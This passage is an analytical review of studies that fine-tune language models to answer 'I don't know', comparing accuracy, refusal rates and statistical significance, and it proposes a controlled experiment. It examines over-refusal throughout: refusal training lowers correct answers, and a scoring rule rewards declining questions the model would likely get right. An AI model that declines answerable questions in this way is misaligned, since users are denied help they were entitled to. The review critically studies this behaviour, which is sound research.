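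Zhu and colleagues propose two causes. First, a model may represent two questions almost identically but answer only one correctly before fine-tuning. The training data then pairs that question with its answer and the other with "I don't know", and the refusal spreads to questions the model can answer. Second, fine-tuning changes what the model can answer, while the "I don't know" labels still reflect what it could answer beforehand.

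To test the second cause, they briefly fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on MMLU questions it already answered correctly and confidently. The probability it gave the correct option then rose on 69% of the questions where it had been below 50%. This counts any rise, however small, so the model may still have answered many of these questions wrong. On TriviaQA, where they measured success over ten sampled answers, 12% to 23% of such questions improved.

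Their method, CRaFT, labels a question "I don't know" only if the model was usually wrong, varied in its answers, and did not improve in the trial fine-tuning. The table shows LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's right and wrong answers as shares of all questions. The models tested on MMLU and ARC-Challenge were trained on MMLU questions, and the others were trained on TriviaQA.

| Right / wrong | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
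|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% / 33.1% | 80.6% / 19.5% | 66.8% / 33.2% | 40.3% / 59.7% |
| Original model, told it may decline | 50.0% / 17.0% | 65.3% / 14.4% | 53.9% / 20.8% | 31.1% / 38.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.5% / 30.5% | 80.3% / 19.7% | 55.0% / 38.1% | 21.0% / 48.5% |
| Refusal training, by correctness alone | 63.9% / 21.6% | 79.4% / 16.2% | 45.4% / 13.2% | 17.2% / 25.6% |
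| CRaFT | 53.3% / 9.6% | 74.1% / 12.7% | 43.5% / 10.9% | 19.0% / 27.5% |

Both kinds of refusal training gave fewer correct answers than ordinary fine-tuning on all four tests. On TriviaQA, though, over half of the drop from the original model also occurs with ordinary fine-tuning, so refusals aren't responsible for all of it.

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a remedy for over-refusal, but it gave fewer right answers than the simpler refusal training in three of these four cases, and in all four cases with an older model, LLaMA2-7B-Chat. What it mostly reduces is wrong answers. It counts as an improvement because of their score, which subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer:

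Score = share right − share wrong × (original share right ÷ original share wrong)

On MMLU, CRaFT scores about 34 and the simpler method about 20. The penalty for a wrong answer is 66.8 ÷ 33.1, so one wrong answer cancels out about two right ones. By the threshold arithmetic that Kalai and colleagues use, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 67%, the original model's accuracy. A model can therefore raise its score by declining questions it would get right 60% of the time, which many users would call over-refusal.

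The training mix probably made refusals more common too. In both kinds of refusal training, four of every five examples had "I don't know" as the answer, so a model that learned nothing about which questions were hard would still decline about 80% of all questions.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the loss with a more flexible target. In the second half of training, the training loss on each question was the smaller of the loss on the correct answer and the loss on "unknown". On out-of-domain ParaRel, LLaMA-13B then answered 55.8% of the questions, against 30.2% with R-Tuning-R. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was lower, at 60.4% against 76.1%, but it got more of all the questions right, at 33.7% against 23.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no fine-tuning method can give both high accuracy and a high answer rate, because a model's knowledge is limited.

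Becker and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-4B shows the same cost in a newer model.

### Accuracy over all questions

The next table compares accuracy over all questions in the main studies. "Correctness only" means reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers. The last column gives twice the standard error of the difference, a rough limit on how large a difference the choice of test questions could produce by chance. Rows that average several tests have no figure there because the tests differ in size.

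| Source and method | Model | Compared with | Test (questions) | Change, points | Twice the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, R-Tuning-U | LLaMA-13B | Ordinary fine-tuning | ParaRel, in-domain (5,584) | +3.9 | 1.8 |
| | LLaMA-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | MMLU, in-domain (2,439) | +8.6 | 2.8 |
| | LLaMA-13B | Ordinary fine-tuning | MMLU, in-domain (2,439) | −1.1 | 2.8 |
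| Zhang and colleagues, R-Tuning-R | LLaMA-13B | Ordinary fine-tuning | ParaRel, in-domain (5,584) | −28.2 | 1.8 |
| Jang and colleagues, confidence-supervised fine-tuning | Llama-3.2-3B | Original model | GSM8K (about 1,320) | +2.7 | 3.6 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | Original model | MATH-500 (500) | +15.4 | 6.2 |
| Hager and colleagues, uncertainty distillation | Llama-3B | Original model | MMLU (2,000) | −8.1 | 3.1 |
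| Damani and colleagues, RLCR | Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | HotpotQA (1,000) | −0.9 | 4.3 |
| Lee and Lee, RLCR | Llama-8B | Correctness only | Six mathematics tests | −7.4 | |
| Tan, Lin and colleagues, RLCR's reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Correctness only | DeepMath, three levels | −1.4 to −2.1 | |
| Ma and colleagues, DCPO | Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | Five mathematics tests | +0.4 | |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, DCPO | Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | Eight mathematics tests | +0.5 | |
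| Xie and colleagues, EUA-Cal | Three models | Ordinary fine-tuning | Nine comparisons, three runs each | +0.2 | |

The first row shows how to calculate the limit. R-Tuning-U got 70.47% of 5,584 questions right, and ordinary fine-tuning got 66.53%. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.7047 × 0.2953 ÷ 5,584 + 0.6653 × 0.3347 ÷ 5,584) = 0.0088

If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the gain would be 0.88 points, and the gain of 3.9 points is about 4.5 times as large. The actual standard error is smaller because both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones. For example, it would be about 0.5 points if only R-Tuning-U were right on 9.0% of the questions and only the ordinary model on 5.1%. Readers could calculate it exactly if researchers published which questions each model got right.

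In four of the 11 cases with exact accuracies, R-Tuning-U's gain over ordinary fine-tuning exceeds twice the standard error, while none of its losses does. Those four gains are between 4.5 and 11 standard errors, too large to be explained by chance in which questions were tested. Random variation between training runs might explain them, and a larger test set wouldn't reduce that variation. If repeated runs of each method had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the gain in the first row would be only about twice the combined standard error.

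Some of the ordinary fine-tuning runs seem to have scored low by chance. On out-of-domain ParaRel, ordinary fine-tuning gave 41.8% accuracy with LLaMA-13B and 43.4% with LLaMA-7B. The two models were equally accurate before tuning, so the larger one should have done at least as well. If it had matched the smaller one, R-Tuning-U's lead with LLaMA-13B would have been 5.0 points instead of 6.6, which is still a large gain.

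Jang and colleagues' accuracy gain is within the range of chance on GSM8K and well outside it on MATH-500, though formatting errors by the original model may account for part of the MATH-500 gain. The clearest losses come from R-Tuning-R, where the model refuses to answer some questions, and from uncertainty distillation, which trains on wrong answers as well as right ones. For RLCR and DCPO, most differences are small, and the averages include competition exams with 30 problems. At 40% accuracy, the score from a single attempt at such an exam has a standard error of nine percentage points.

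### An experiment that could settle it

A better test of R-Tuning-U would fine-tune the same base model on the same questions and correct answers in four ways:

| Version | What changes in training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing |
| True labels | "I am sure" or "I am unsure" follows each answer, according to how much the base model's samples agreed |
| Shuffled labels | The same phrases follow the answers, in the same numbers but at random |
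| Softened targets | No phrase, but a lower target probability for the correct answer |

Shuffled labels test whether the longer examples alone could explain a gain, and softened targets test whether training the model less strongly towards certainty could. The experiment would show that learning which questions are uncertain improves the answers only if true labels beat all three other versions. Jang and colleagues ran the closest existing control, with random labels, but it was inconclusive.

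Every version should get the same compute. For ParaRel, R-Tuning-U needs 55,750 sampled answers before training starts, so the other versions should get an equal amount of compute for extra tuning. Zhang and colleagues tried three learning rates and three batch sizes on the training set, but do not say whether they did so separately for each method. Each version should have its own search over these settings, using separate validation questions. For models that reason before answering, the limit on solution length should also be the same for every version.

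All the models should then answer every test question once, with no option to decline, and the main result should be the share of all questions each model gets right. Researchers can compare calibration in the same experiment if they measure confidence the same way for every model, for instance by the probability of the answer. They should also recalibrate a copy of the ordinary model, using temperature scaling fitted on held-out questions, as the baseline that uncertainty training has to beat on calibration.

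The experiment would need several runs of each version. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. With five runs per version and 10,000 test questions, the standard error of a difference is about 0.9 points if errors are independent, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.6 points. Comparing the models question by question could lower the detectable gain to about two points, which is less than R-Tuning-U's average gain of 2.7. The original models and training sets are small enough that a university group could run each version five times. The experiment should include a current base model as well as one of the originals, because a gain that appears only with LLaMA-7B would be weak evidence about models in use.
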